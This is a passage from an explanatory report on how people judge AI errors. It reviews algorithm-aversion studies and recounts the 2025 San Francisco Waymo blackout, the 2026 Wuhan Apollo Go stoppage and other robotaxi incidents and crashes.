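If an error feels as bad as its square root, a machine that is always off by 4 scores √4 = 2, while a person who is exactly right half the time and off by 9 the other half scores (√0 + √9) / 2 = 1.5. Anyone who judges this way will choose the person, even though the person's average error is 4.5 and the machine's is 4. Algorithms tend to be consistent, while people are erratic enough to be very accurate now and then. Chicago Booth reports that participants in one of these experiments paid more to upgrade to a forecaster with a better chance of perfection, even though their expected earnings were the same. When Dietvorst and Bharti made a task more uncertain, so that nobody could often be exactly right, more people preferred their own predictions to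 the best possible algorithm's.

By the same formula, nine failures of size 1 feel as bad as 9 in total, while one failure of size 9 feels as bad as 3. If people judged AI agents this way, many small failures would lose more goodwill than a rare large one, as the total version of the claim about strandings predicts. But Dietvorst and Bharti studied errors that all lie on one scale, and an injury differs from a delay in kind. Their theory also fits the 2015 results poorly. Dietvorst and Bharti found that people chose their own predictions because they thought they had a better chance than the model of being exactly right. Participants in the 2015 airline studies thought the model had the better chance, and often still bet on themselves.

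### How large the error is, and what people are used to

In *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022), researchers at MIT varied the size of an AI's and a human forecaster's errors in a prediction task. Algorithm aversion disappeared as the AI's error became smaller or the human's became larger. People abandoned the AI when its error was larger than the error they expected from a human, not because it did worse than they had expected of it.

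This seems to conflict with the idea that people demand perfection from machines, and it suggests that strandings are especially damaging. Passengers know that human drivers take wrong turns and crash, so a robotaxi that occasionally does the same may still compare well. But very few have had a taxi driver stop on an expressway and sit there in silence for two hours, so a robotaxi that did this would seem worse than a human driver even if the stop did no harm. The MIT experiments used only numerical predictions, so applying their results to stopped cars is a guess.

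People may also judge machines harshly because using them is new. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, gave 594 people a story about a college that tested how well it screened applicants. The test used 100 old applications, 30 of them from students who had failed to graduate, and the screener missed 16 of those 30. The screener was an admissions officer in some versions and an algorithm in others. The story also described one of the two as the normal method, which 85% of colleges used and which this college had used for ten years and depended on for admissions.

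Participants rated how serious the mistake was and how much it worried them, on scales from 1 to 6. When human officers were the normal method, the algorithm's mistake averaged 5.01 and the officer's identical mistake 4.23. The gap was smaller when algorithms were normal, at 4.91 against 4.60, and some of the participants' recommendations for the future even showed a bias against the human. A second study, about checking the quality of loudspeakers, brought the total to 1,199 people. If this carries over to AI agents, part of the penalty should fade as robotaxis become ordinary, and a city's first stoppages would hurt a company more than later ones of the same length. However, participants were only reading stories and had nothing at stake.

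### Evidence that people prefer machines or excuse them

Before they have seen any errors, people often trust algorithms more than other people. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, gave them advice and let them guess again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. Half read that it came from other people and half that it came from an algorithm. Both were true, since the figure was an average of earlier participants' guesses. The researchers measured how far each person moved toward the advice:

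weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guessed 143 pounds, saw advice of 163 and then guessed 153 moved halfway, giving the advice a weight of 50%. On average, participants gave the advice a weight of 45% when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from people. The gap was similar when they forecast how songs would place in the charts (37% against 21%). It also held when they predicted whom a stranger would find attractive (38% against 26%), where one might expect people to trust other people's judgement. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average they expected participants to rely more on advice from people.

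Logg and colleagues used the airline task from the 2015 studies without showing participants how the forecasters had performed. Asked whose forecast to bet on, 88% chose the algorithm over another participant, and 66% chose it over themselves. This is consistent with the 2015 studies, where participants who had not seen the forecasters perform also preferred the model or were indifferent. Together, the findings suggest that people start out fairly well disposed to algorithms and become less so when they see them make mistakes. Experience in forecasting weakened the preference. In a test with 70 US national security professionals, the professionals largely ignored the advice they were given, whether it came from people or an algorithm.

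People who accept a formula that guesses weights will not necessarily accept a driverless car, since most Americans in the Pew survey were uncomfortable with the idea of riding in one.

Some studies have found no extra penalty for a machine's error. In a financial advice experiment reported in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), people initially followed a human adviser and an algorithm at nearly the same rate, 56% and 57.7%. After a failure on the seventh day, the rates were still close, at 56% and 54%. The participants came from an online work platform, and the researchers suspected that such people were unusually comfortable with technology.

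Lin, in *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, used 221,000 real decisions about insulin doses to test whether people lose confidence in an algorithm's judgement faster than in their own. Patients appeared more forgiving of the algorithm's errors than of their own. The result carries some weight because these decisions matter far more to the people making them than a one-dollar bonus does. But patients who depend on dosing advice every day may be more tolerant of errors than someone who can call another taxi, and any who gave up on the algorithm early would contribute few decisions to the data.

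How much people blame a company can also differ from how willing they are to use its machine. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, ran eight experiments on how consumers respond when a brand's error causes harm. Consumers reacted less negatively to the brand when an algorithm had made the error than when a person had, because they saw the algorithm as having less of a mind and so held it less responsible.

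Companies that run AI agents may not benefit from this, because Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi also found that consumers become less forgiving when the algorithm seems humanlike, when it uses machine learning, and when its task is subjective or involves interacting with people. A voice assistant that has a name and uses machine learning meets nearly all of these conditions, and so does a customer-service chatbot. A robotaxi also uses machine learning and interacts with its passenger. Studies of blame in car crashes and of service failures by bots and humans test such cases more directly.

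Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (September 2026) showed 166 people a video of a technician scanning a patient's leg for a blood clot. In some versions the technician made two errors and corrected them, with help from either an AI or a reference book. The researchers combined the results with those of an earlier study of academic advisers, for a total of 323 people. An expert's errors lowered all eight ratings of the expert, including trust and willingness to use them again, but had no significant effect on trust in the AI. This is weaker evidence that people judge humans more harshly than it first appears, because the errors were the expert's and not the AI's.

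In the study by Kim and colleagues, the AI was never wrong. Its job was to catch the human's mistakes, so participants had no reason to trust it less. The study also did not test whether trust fell more for the human than for the AI. It found that people blame whoever made the mistake, even when someone else fixes it in time. This suggests that when a company's remote staff quickly rescue a stuck robotaxi, trust in the car may not fully recover. The finding doesn't show whether people would forgive a human driver sooner.

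### What the pooled evidence says

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion to AI (Cohen's *d* of −0.21, meaning that reactions to AI were about a fifth of a standard deviation less favourable). If reactions are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person reacting to a human would be more favourable than a randomly chosen person reacting to an AI about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no aversion. The size of the effect varied with the subject and with what researchers called the AI. Zehnle and colleagues argue that the aversion is changing fast and is often a product of how researchers study it.

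Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, tried to explain why the findings disagree. They analysed 163 studies covering 93 kinds of decision, from detecting fraud to diagnosing cancer. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), they found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and that the decision doesn't need to account for their personal circumstances. If either condition fails, people prefer the human.

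By this account, a machine suits an ordinary taxi ride because one passenger's trip is much like another's. It is less suited to helping when the car gets stuck, because the right response depends on whether the passenger is, for example, late for a flight, frightened, or travelling with a sick child. The same person could reasonably prefer a machine to drive and a human to deal with the breakdown. In that case, a handoff to an employee matters more to acceptance than a small improvement in driving. Qin and colleagues did not study strandings, so this extrapolates from their two conditions.

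They also found that people were more favourable to physical robots than to software. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) adds that appreciation was stronger in studies that measured attitudes than in those that measured behaviour. Surveys that ask people how they feel about AI agents may therefore overstate how many will use them. Neither team's averages measure how much a person's view changes after a failure, which is what Dietvorst and colleagues studied.

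### Mistakes by generative AI

Most of these studies used simple formulas, and some used only imaginary ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how people react to errors by a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Such tools often fail at tasks humans find easy and succeed at tasks humans find hard. The researchers expected errors on easy tasks to put people off more, because they make a tool look unpredictable. They preregistered this and their other hypotheses, recording them before collecting data.

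In a study presented in April 2026, 577 US adults watched a tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions and saw it fail on one, three or five of them. For some participants the failures were on the simplest diagrams, and for others on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool with their own instructions, with a 50-cent reward if it drew the right diagram. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under these rules the best strategy was to bid exactly what the chance was worth to you, so the bids measure how much people were willing to rely on the tool.

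| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| More errors lower bids | Supported: average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five |
| Errors on easy diagrams lower bids more than errors on hard ones | Not supported: 23 cents against 25, a difference that could be chance |
| The extra penalty for easy errors grows when there are several errors | Not supported |
| Making errors on easy diagrams is at least as bad as making two more errors on hard ones | Supported for three easy errors against five hard ones, but not for one against three |

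Easy errors lowered participants' general expectations of how useful AI would be to them significantly more than hard errors did, even though the bids barely differed. Bids from people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI may have depended more than other people's on which diagrams the tool got wrong. Anthis and colleagues found that pattern only in a follow-up analysis, so it needs a new test.

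Bids were 6 cents lower after five errors in ten than after one. If participants had assumed that the tool would keep failing at the rate they had seen, the value of using it would have dropped by 20 cents, from 45 to 25. Bids were low from the start, perhaps because people doubted their own ability to write the instructions or disliked the risk of losing money, but participants did not abandon the tool after a few mistakes. The experiment had no human illustrator for comparison, so it cannot show whether they would have been more forgiving of a person.

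Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may put up with a machine that fails in strange ways if they can predict when it will fail. Their participants could work out the pattern because the failures were all at one end of the difficulty scale. A robotaxi passenger has no such pattern to go on, because the car can get stuck on a road it has driven many times without trouble.

### Wrong answers and being stuck

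Nearly all of these experiments tested reactions to wrong answers. Participants learned that a forecast was off by some amount, or that a diagram was wrong, and then made a choice involving money or gave a rating. The error did them little harm, and they could move on to the next question without waiting for the machine.

People may judge a machine's mistake more harshly when it leaves them stuck, because they lose the control that seems to make them tolerant. *When Algorithms Err* (2023) found that whether an algorithm's errors come early or late affects how much people rely on it, but not when people have more control over how to use its predictions. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) found that people were significantly more willing to choose a model if they could adjust its predictions, as Dietvorst and colleagues had found earlier. Showing people how the model reached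 its predictions had only a small effect, which could have been due to chance. A passenger stuck in a driverless car can't adjust anything, and the small effect of transparency gives some reason to doubt that a better explanation on the car's screen would make up for that.

People may also judge a failure more mildly when it injures no one. A car that stops when it can't handle a situation can look cautious, and a stop is easier to excuse than a collision. Participants in the robot experiment thought the brief freeze was the least serious failure.

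A fair test would compare passengers whose robotaxi stops for half an hour with passengers whose human driver stops for just as long and for the same reason. Even then, the human driver could explain the problem and call for help, so those passengers might be more forgiving because they were less helpless, regardless of their views on machines.

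## Robotaxis that stop and leave people stuck

When the traffic lights at a junction have gone out, a robotaxi can usually check that the way is clear and drive on, as a taxi driver would. Sometimes its software can't establish that the way is clear, so the car stops and sends a request for guidance to remote assistance, staff who help driverless cars from a distance. On most days they answer quickly and the ride continues. The car gets stuck when they don't answer, or when their answer isn't enough to get it moving.

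An answer may not be enough because remote staff generally don't drive the car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's agents do not watch cars continuously. They respond to requests with advice, which the software uses or rejects. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, some of Waymo's US staff could prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but the company told Congress in February 2026 that they had never done so outside training. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven driverless-vehicle companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. If none of this works, someone has to travel to the car.

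Remote agents can also give wrong advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation of a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent supplied incorrect information. Agents who answer faster to keep passengers moving may make more such mistakes.

Driverless cars are supposed to have a fallback for when they can't reach staff in time. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars would then typically pull off to the side of the road. In the San Francisco and Wuhan stoppages, many cars stopped in traffic instead. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, objects to calling such cars "level 4", the industry's grade for cars that need no human to take over in the conditions they are built for. Smith thinks a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't arguably belongs a grade lower.

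### Why a queue that copes can suddenly fail

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. This works as long as few cars need help at the same moment. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their cars need help, so the example here uses Waymo's real number of agents but invented numbers of requests.

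Suppose an agent takes one minute to deal with a request. Seventy agents can then answer 70 requests a minute.

| Invented example | Requests per minute | Cars waiting after 55 minutes | Wait for the next car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 50 | almost none | almost none |
| Busy evening | 65 | a handful | a few seconds |
| Blackout | 80 | 550 | about 8 minutes |

When requests rise from 50 to 65 a minute, passengers wait a few seconds longer. Another 15 a minute brings the total to 80, which is 10 more than the staff can answer each minute, so the wait keeps growing for as long as the surge lasts. If requests then dropped back to 50 a minute, the staff would still need almost half an hour to clear the queue.

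A real queue would eventually level off, because waiting cars send no new requests. But by then hundreds of cars would be standing still and getting in the way of others. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in the pictures from San Francisco. If four are stopped nose to tail and staff answer the last one first, none can move. Smith suspects that companies sort and assign requests badly when there are too many, which could make delays longer than the staff shortage alone would.

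The number of requests also depends on the rules companies give their cars. Waymo's cars request confirmation at some dark traffic lights because of a precaution the company adopted when its fleet was much smaller. The precaution had worked in smaller power cuts, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there, Fortune (2025) reported. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Some Waymos put on their hazard lights and stopped short of a junction, while others stopped in the middle of it, so drivers had to swerve around them.

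Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees robotaxi passenger services, that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and occasionally ask for confirmation. It reported no notable trouble in the first hours of the blackout, but at about 5pm requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stayed stopped at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55pm and resumed it the next day, except in areas still without power. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, an executive later explained that Waymo had not cancelled trips sooner because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations.

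Waymo had 829 cars in the area affected by the blackout between noon and 11pm, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, or about two each. The most common figure, over 1,500 stalled Waymos, is therefore misleading, though SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, used it. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car after the others, at least 63 by SFCTA's count. A Waymo spokesman told KQED (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026) that the company's roadside crews and tow trucks had made 62 retrievals, and that police or fire crews had moved two more cars.

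Waymo also points out that some of the 1,593 stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, fewer than one crossing in four would have involved a wait of two minutes or more. So the software coped with most of the dark signals, but the ones it couldn't handle alone were enough to overwhelm the staff.

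It is still unknown how long the cars blocked the road. At a conference with regulators on 9 January, Waymo declined to give even the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the totals three weeks later, but not how long the stops lasted or where they happened, so the public figures count a two-minute stop the same as an hour-long one.

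### Ambulances, fire engines and a hotline on hold

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account, which the agency filed with the commission on behalf of itself and the police, fire and emergency departments. The agency counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2pm and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. Most reports came between 6pm and 8pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. This timing is consistent with an overloaded queue, since staff had a backlog to clear and the empty cars still had to get through dark junctions to park.

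Three of the incidents delayed fire department crews. The earliest was at the burning substation, where the first unit arrived at 2:20pm and firefighters had to move a Waymo to make room for other units. This was well before the surge that Waymo describes. One car is weak evidence about a fleet of 829, but the head of the emergency department later told a hearing that problems with the cars had begun almost immediately.

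At 5:14pm the city dispatched an ambulance to an address near 7th Street, but a disabled Waymo blocked its way. Staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews at 5:28pm to ask the company to move the car, and called again at 5:55pm to ask when its team would arrive. The ambulance reached the address 40 minutes late.

While that ambulance was waiting, a building caught fire near Grant Avenue. The first fire engine reached it at 5:36pm, but a Waymo fully blocked the street and held up another unit. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43pm and was still on hold ten minutes later.

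Waymo told the city that the surge in requests had delayed both its cars and its hotline, so the company's means of rescuing stopped cars failed when it was most needed. City dispatchers called the hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold, including one call of 53 minutes. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned a Waymo chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road immediately. According to SFMTA, dispatchers had also failed to get help from the hotline during an emergency in June 2025, until the mayor sent a text. Passengers with the same problem can't rely on a mayor to intervene.

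San Francisco is careful about how much of this it blames on the cars. It keeps its records to run emergency services, not to track robotaxis, and staff under pressure left incidents out. The blackout itself also caused delays. Calls to 911 rose by about 40% that day, and the large majority had nothing to do with driverless cars.

Both accounts contain almost nothing about the passengers. When the commission asked Waymo whether there had been people in the stopped cars, the company described its procedures without giving a number. Under those procedures, riders should stay seated with their belts on, though they may choose to get out, and a support team contacts them if the software detects that a trip has been interrupted. There is no record of whether that team kept up on 20 December.

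### The hearing in March

On 2 March 2026, a committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, questioned Waymo about the blackout. Sam Cooper, who manages the company's incident response, apologised and took responsibility for poor communication. Waymo had by then updated its software so that cars get information about blackouts in their area and send fewer requests at dark traffic signals. It had also set up an alert for surges in requests, given hotline staff more training and begun sorting problems by urgency.

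These changes deal with a repeat of the same blackout, but the supervisors wanted to know about the next emergency and got few answers. According to SFCTA, Waymo wouldn't give the ratio of remote staff to cars, say when it would have enough staff to respond faster, or say how long its cars had obstructed traffic. KQED reports that Cooper would not commit to feeding the fire department's "avoid the area" alerts directly into the cars' software.

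Supervisor Bilal Mahmood was incredulous that some of the people advising the cars worked in the Philippines. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, replied that their location had made no difference in the blackout. That is plausible, because Waymo puts the typical one-way delay at about 250 milliseconds for staff abroad and 150 for staff in the US, while cars that night waited for minutes. A shortage of available staff would explain waits that long.

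Mahmood had a stronger point about the hotline. A state law required companies, from July 2026, to connect emergency crews to a human within 30 seconds, and the head of the city's emergency department had just told the hearing about the 53-minute call. Supervisor Myrna Melgar said afterwards that Waymo's support was adequate for "the day-to-day" but not for a disaster. The queue in the example behaves the same way.

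The anger at the hearing is an imperfect measure of how the stoppages affected public acceptance. Unions and ride-hailing drivers had rallied outside City Hall beforehand, and The Voice of San Francisco reported that most of the public comment was about jobs. Drivers who stand to lose work to robotaxis had reason to oppose them before any car stopped. The city could also do little in response, because California's state agencies control most of the rules for Waymo.

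### The Wuhan stoppage

Apollo Go's cars in Wuhan stopped without a blackout. Police began receiving reports at 8:57pm on 31 March 2026 that the cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). DZRH's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by system failure, police say* describes a video in which a traffic police officer said at least 100 cars had stopped. Some stood in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with hazard lights flashing.

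Police attributed the stoppage to a "system malfunction". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Jiemian News that when so many cars stop at once, the cause is more likely to be a break in communication between the cars and the company's computers than a fault in the driving software. If he is right, the staff in Wuhan may have been unable to reach the cars at all, and having more of them might not have helped. In San Francisco, more staff would have helped, because Waymo's requests reached the staff but there were too many of them. Zhu thought that the cars in Wuhan should have been able to pull over to the roadside regardless.

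This is still an educated guess about the cause, because neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details as of late July, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026).

Passengers other than Lu, who was stuck on the expressway, also had trouble getting help. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reported failed SOS buttons, busy hotlines and waits of up to nearly two hours. The Independent's *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) described a passenger whose screen showed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger pressed the SOS button, heard that staff were on their way, and finally opened the door and left.

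Lu told one outlet that the emergency system was useless, but Jiemian News reported him saying that his car pulled off the main carriageway once the system responded. Perhaps the system responded late, which would have felt much like no response to someone sitting among moving trucks.

Passengers could open the doors, but traffic kept some of them inside. They called the police, who went from car to car with Apollo Go staff, got people out and towed the vehicles away. Everyone was out by the early hours of 1 April. The company offered Lu two free rides and two vouchers worth 20 yuan (about $3) each, which Lu thought too little for the lost time and distress.

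### The freeze on permits

The consequences seemed local for a month, until Bloomberg reported on 29 April that China had stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles. Three agencies, including the industry ministry, had called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review their safety monitoring. The freeze barred companies from adding cars to their fleets, starting new tests or entering new cities, according to The Edge Singapore's copy of the report, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Baidu's service in Wuhan was also suspended.

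The freeze also affected companies whose cars had not stopped, limiting their growth but letting their existing services continue. Shares in Pony AI and WeRide, two of Baidu's rivals, fell by about 2% on the day of the report, and Baidu's fell by as much as 3.9%.

The evidence for the freeze on new permits comes from unnamed officials. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* notes that Reuters could not immediately verify it, and the ministries did not respond to questions. Bloomberg's later report on the resumption also relies on unnamed sources, though it names Momenta as having received one of the first new permits, for trials in Shenzhen.

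By that account, the national review ended in late June and permits resumed city by city in July. Wuhan residents had been posting pictures of Apollo Go cars back on the streets since early July, some with safety drivers. In August, the authorities proposed road-safety legislation that would set specific duties for driverless vehicles and their makers, according to the OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026).

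The Wuhan case is good evidence that a stoppage without reported injuries can lead officials to block a whole industry from expanding, at least for about three months. It is weaker evidence about how ordinary people feel. China had already frozen approvals once, for several months from late 2024, after Wuhan residents protested that Apollo Go would take taxi drivers' jobs. Officials who were already nervous about robotaxis may have reacted more strongly to the stoppage. San Francisco's stoppage also blocked emergency crews, yet Waymo was carrying passengers again the next day.

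### Floods and fireworks

Waymo had fixed how its cars respond to blackouts, but other unusual conditions kept stopping them in 2026. On 20 May, an empty Waymo got stuck on a flooded street in Atlanta, less than two weeks after the company had updated the software in all 3,791 of its vehicles to keep them from driving into standing water. Waymo paused service in five US cities the next day, according to The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods*.

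After the Fourth of July fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge, dozens of Waymos stalled in the gridlock in San Francisco. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that several ran out of battery, so remote advice could not get them moving and crews had to tow them. One resident sat in traffic for two hours, and people got out of their own cars to yell at the empty Waymos. Large crowds leaving a fireworks show cause traffic jams even without robotaxis, so the Waymos were not responsible for the entire two-hour delay.

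On 18 November 2026, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco, and several Waymos got stuck and held up traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo paused its Bay Area service at around 11am. It said it had tracked the storm and cut the number of cars on the road beforehand, according to The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents (2026, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). The day before, California had ordered the company's cars off its freeways as an "imminent hazard" because of how they behaved near construction zones, which was unrelated to the flood (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*).

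With more storms forecast for Thanksgiving, Waymo stopped Bay Area rides in advance, starting on 23 November, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). In the blackout, it had kept its service going for almost an hour after the requests surged. Stopping early keeps passengers from getting stuck on a flooded road. But people who relied on the cars had to find another way home in the rain, and they would probably count that as a failure too, though a much smaller one.

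### What a stopped car costs the people around it

Passengers mostly lost time, and some were frightened. People outside the cars often had even less control over what happened. Joseph Augusto, a ride-hailing driver, told regulators he got stuck in heavy rain behind a stalled Waymo during the blackout, with "no driver, no quick response". Like the woman who waited 50 minutes behind two Waymos, he had no trip to cancel, and nobody at Waymo had any reason to know he was there.

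Stopped Waymos also blocked city buses or trams in seven of the 42 incidents that San Francisco counted, delaying one bus or tram by 41 minutes. If 40 people were on board, they lost more than 27 hours in total, far more than a single stranded rider would lose. The formula for lost acceptance should count these passengers among the people an event affects, although some of them may have blamed the blackout or the bus service.

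Emergency crews lose working time even when they get through. According to San Francisco's filing, firefighters blocked by a driverless car walk up to it and try hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's outside speaker. If the remote staff can't move the car either, the company may release it so that a firefighter can drive it away. City officials complained that this had made their crews the default roadside assistance for a private company, and Waymo agreed at a hearing that the city relied on its crews too much for this. The day before the hearing, a Waymo had blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas.

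Three blocked responses is a small number on a day when San Francisco's fire department took 801 calls, though the city believes its count missed some. The city worries more about an earthquake, when there could be more fires, more robotaxis and no phone network to reach them through. Smith points out that if the blackout had also taken down the wireless networks, the cars could not have received any help.

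A stopped car can also hurt people directly. In Wuhan, the driver of a Tank 300, a large off-road vehicle, could not avoid hitting an Apollo Go car stopped on an elevated road. The crash wrecked the front of the Tank, and the authorities held both sides partly liable, according to ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026). Police reported no injuries that night.

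## Stopped cars compared with injury crashes

Robotaxi riders learn about the cars' failures from their own trips, while everyone else learns about them mostly from the news. Psychologists have found that these two ways of learning can lead people to opposite choices about the same risk, an effect called the description–experience gap. This is a reason to expect that crashes put off people who have never ridden, while stopped cars put off people who have.

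### Learning about rare events

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues asked 100 students at the Technion in Israel to choose between pairs of gambles for real money. Half the students read what each gamble could pay and how likely each result was. The other half saw only two buttons on a screen. Each click on a button showed one random result from its gamble, and these students could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for money.

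There were six pairs, and 25 students in each group made each choice. The table shows four of the pairs, with amounts in points worth 2 cents each.

| Gamble with the rare event | Alternative | Chose the gamble after reading about it | Chose the gamble after trying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win 4, but a 20% chance of nothing | Win 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for sure | 36% | 72% |
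| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32 is the closest to a risk of injury. Most students who read about the large loss paid to avoid it, while most who had tried the gamble accepted the risk. The two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points across all six pairs. Students who read the descriptions chose as if rare events were more likely than they were, and students who tried the gambles chose as if rare events were less likely.

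One reason is that people who learn by trying often never see the rare event. The typical student clicked only 15 times before choosing. Of the 25 who tried the gamble with a 10% chance of winning 32, 18 never saw a win. That can't be the whole reason, because many studies cited in *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience* found a gap even after accounting for unlucky samples.

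The effect is also usually smaller than in the 2004 experiment. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) reports an average gap of 18.7 points when people choose between a risky option and a safe one, and 7 points when both options are risky. Robotaxis and human drivers are both risky, so the 7-point gap may be the better guide.

An example with invented rates shows what this could mean for robotaxis. Suppose that one ride in 200 ends in a long stop and one in a million injures someone, and that 100,000 riders take 50 rides each. About 22,000 of them will sit through at least one long stop, and only about five rides will injure anyone. Almost every rider will finish 50 rides without an injury and will tend to treat an injury as something that doesn't happen. People who don't ride will hear about the injuries on the news and may greatly overestimate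 how common they are.

The prediction that stops put off riders is weaker than it looks, because 78,000 riders in the example never have a long stop either, and the gap implies that they will underrate the risk of one. Stops will put off riders in general only if most riders experience them or the minority who do are very angry.

The gap also doesn't explain why crashes in particular would put off non-riders, because it applies to any rare event that people hear about, including the mass stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan. News reports differ from the descriptions in the experiment, too, because they seldom give the odds. Hertwig and Wulff also leave open whether watching something happen to another person counts as experience, which matters when passengers post videos from inside a stopped car.

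### The Uber and Cruise crashes

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself, with a backup driver on board, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber halted its self-driving tests in Tempe, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto (Korosec, 2018, *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*).

AAA, an American motoring organisation, asked drivers before and after the crash whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle.

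| AAA survey | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018, weeks after the Uber crash | 73% |
| March 2019 | 71% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023, before the Cruise crash | 68% |
| 2025 | 61% |

The April 2018 poll had 1,014 respondents and a margin of error of 4 points, according to Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars Still Scare a Majority of Americans* (2018). If the December poll was about the same size, a difference of more than about 6 points is unlikely to be chance, so the 10-point rise was probably real. Among millennials, fear rose from 49% to 64%. Fear had hardly fallen a year later, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey*.

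It is less clear how much of the rise the crash caused. Fear had fallen by 15 points during 2017, and even after Herzberg's death it was lower than at the start of 2017. It also rose by 13 points between 2022 and 2023, more than after the Uber crash. Carlist's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* connects that rise with the debate over Tesla's Autopilot, which assists a human driver, and with official investigations of fatal crashes. If that is right, injury crashes caused both rises, but the 2023 rise came from a series of crashes involving a different technology. AAA didn't ask about getting stuck, so its surveys can't show whether stopped cars have ever had a similar effect.

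The October 2023 crash in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman was worse for the company than its stopped cars, even though a human-driven car had first knocked her into the robotaxi's path. After losing its driverless permits, Cruise stopped its self-driving operations. According to Teslarati, it still aimed in 2024 to restart by the end of the year. Instead, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business.

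Cruise was penalised for how it reported the crash as well as for the injury. It at first denied hiding the dragging from California, but in November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. A company that reported the dragging on the first day might have lost its permits for weeks instead of losing the whole programme. Nobody can check this, because no other company had the same crash and reported it honestly.

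Cruise also operated where many people already disliked the cars. JD Power's *Most Consumers Not Embracing Robotaxis in Their Community* (2023) reports a survey from that July, three months before the crash, in which only 27% of people who lived near robotaxis but had not ridden in one were comfortable sharing the road with them. Critics complained about needless stops as well as collisions, so stopped cars may have made it easier for the state to act once someone was hurt.

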